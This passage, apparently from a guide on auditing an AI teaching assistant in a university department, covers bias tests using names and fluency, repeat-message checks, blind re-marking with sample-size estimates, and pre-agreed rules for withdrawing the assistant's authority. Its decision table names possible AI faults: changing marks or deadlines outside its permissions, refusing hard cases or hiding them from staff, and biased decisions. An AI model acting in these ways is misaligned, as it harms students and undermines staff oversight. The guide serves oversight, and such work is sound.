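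Hiding a student's name is not enough to prevent biased grading. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research showing that models can infer who a student is from an essay, as well as research on bias triggered by names. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently when the prompt gave a different race, social class or type of school for the student.

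An audit should test confidence separately from fluency, since a student can write fluently and still sound unsure. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI reviews of research papers, varied the papers' language proficiency and expressed confidence without changing the research. An audit could similarly compare two versions of the same extension request, one beginning "I'd like to use two of my days" and the other "sorry to bother you, I'm not sure if this is allowed".

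The same model can also give different answers to identical messages. When Mazza and Levi ran a difficult labelling task five times, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the items, while two models using SCOPE's checks did so on 5% to 7%. Staff should therefore also send some exact duplicates to see how often the result changes.

Suppose a department sends the assistant 200 pairs of messages that differ only in fluency, and the two versions get different results in ten pairs. If the more fluent version did better in five of those ten, the differences are probably noise. If it did better in nine, the department should look for the cause, because a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

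### Re-marking without the AI's mark

To audit the AI's marks, staff should regularly re-mark a random sample of work without seeing the AI's mark, its comments or the mark the student received. If two people re-mark some of the sample, staff can also compare the AI with a second human marker on that assignment.

A small sample can reveal only a large bias. If the gaps between AI and human marks typically vary by about eight marks, re-marking 30 essays estimates the AI's average leniency to within about three marks. With 100 essays, the margin is about 1.6 marks.

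Blind re-marking can also show whether lecturers really check the AI's drafts. If the marks they approve differ from the AI's by an average of one mark, while blind marks for the same essays differ by an average of six, the lecturers are probably accepting most of what the AI suggests, even if they believe they are reviewing it.

### Who runs the audit, and when to withdraw authority

Neither the instructor who set up the assistant nor the company that sells it should be its only auditor, because both have reasons to want good results. But the instructor knows which mistakes matter most in the course. Kirgis and colleagues likewise want the organisations that use AI agents to set the targets for safety testing, because they know their own risks. A department could have its instructors set the limits and ask staff from another course, or the university's quality office, to read the conversations.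 Reading 300 conversations at three minutes each takes 15 hours, so small departments may want to share the work.

They should decide before term which results will cost the assistant its authority. Otherwise it will be tempting to explain away a bad result in the middle of a busy week. The limits might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Any change to a mark or deadline outside the assistant's permissions | Remove its power to change anything that day |
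| Any hard case that it refused or kept from staff | Send all extension requests to staff until someone finds the cause |
| Wrongful grants clearly above an agreed limit, such as 2% | Stop automatic extensions |
| Different results for students with different names or levels of fluency | Stop the kind of decision affected |
| A new model, prompt or policy | Repeat the tests before the new version decides anything |

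The third row includes the word "clearly" because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three wrongful grants in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so staff should check more cases before drawing a conclusion. Ten in 100 would put the rate at roughly 5% or more, and the automatic extensions should stop. A single hidden refusal justifies a quicker response, because the student may have nobody else to ask.

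If staff can't trust the assistant to grant extra days, they can withdraw that authority but still let it tell students how many they have left and forward their requests. Staff should use the log to find other students affected by the same fault, cancel any penalties it caused, and let students keep extensions they received in good faith. The assistant should pass a test on new cases before it regains that authority, because the repair may have fixed only the cases staff already knew about.

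The department also needs people who can take over the assistant's decisions, and it should name them before launch. If an assistant has been handling 400 extension requests a term and the department has no one else to answer them, staff will be reluctant to withdraw its authority even when the audit clearly calls for it.
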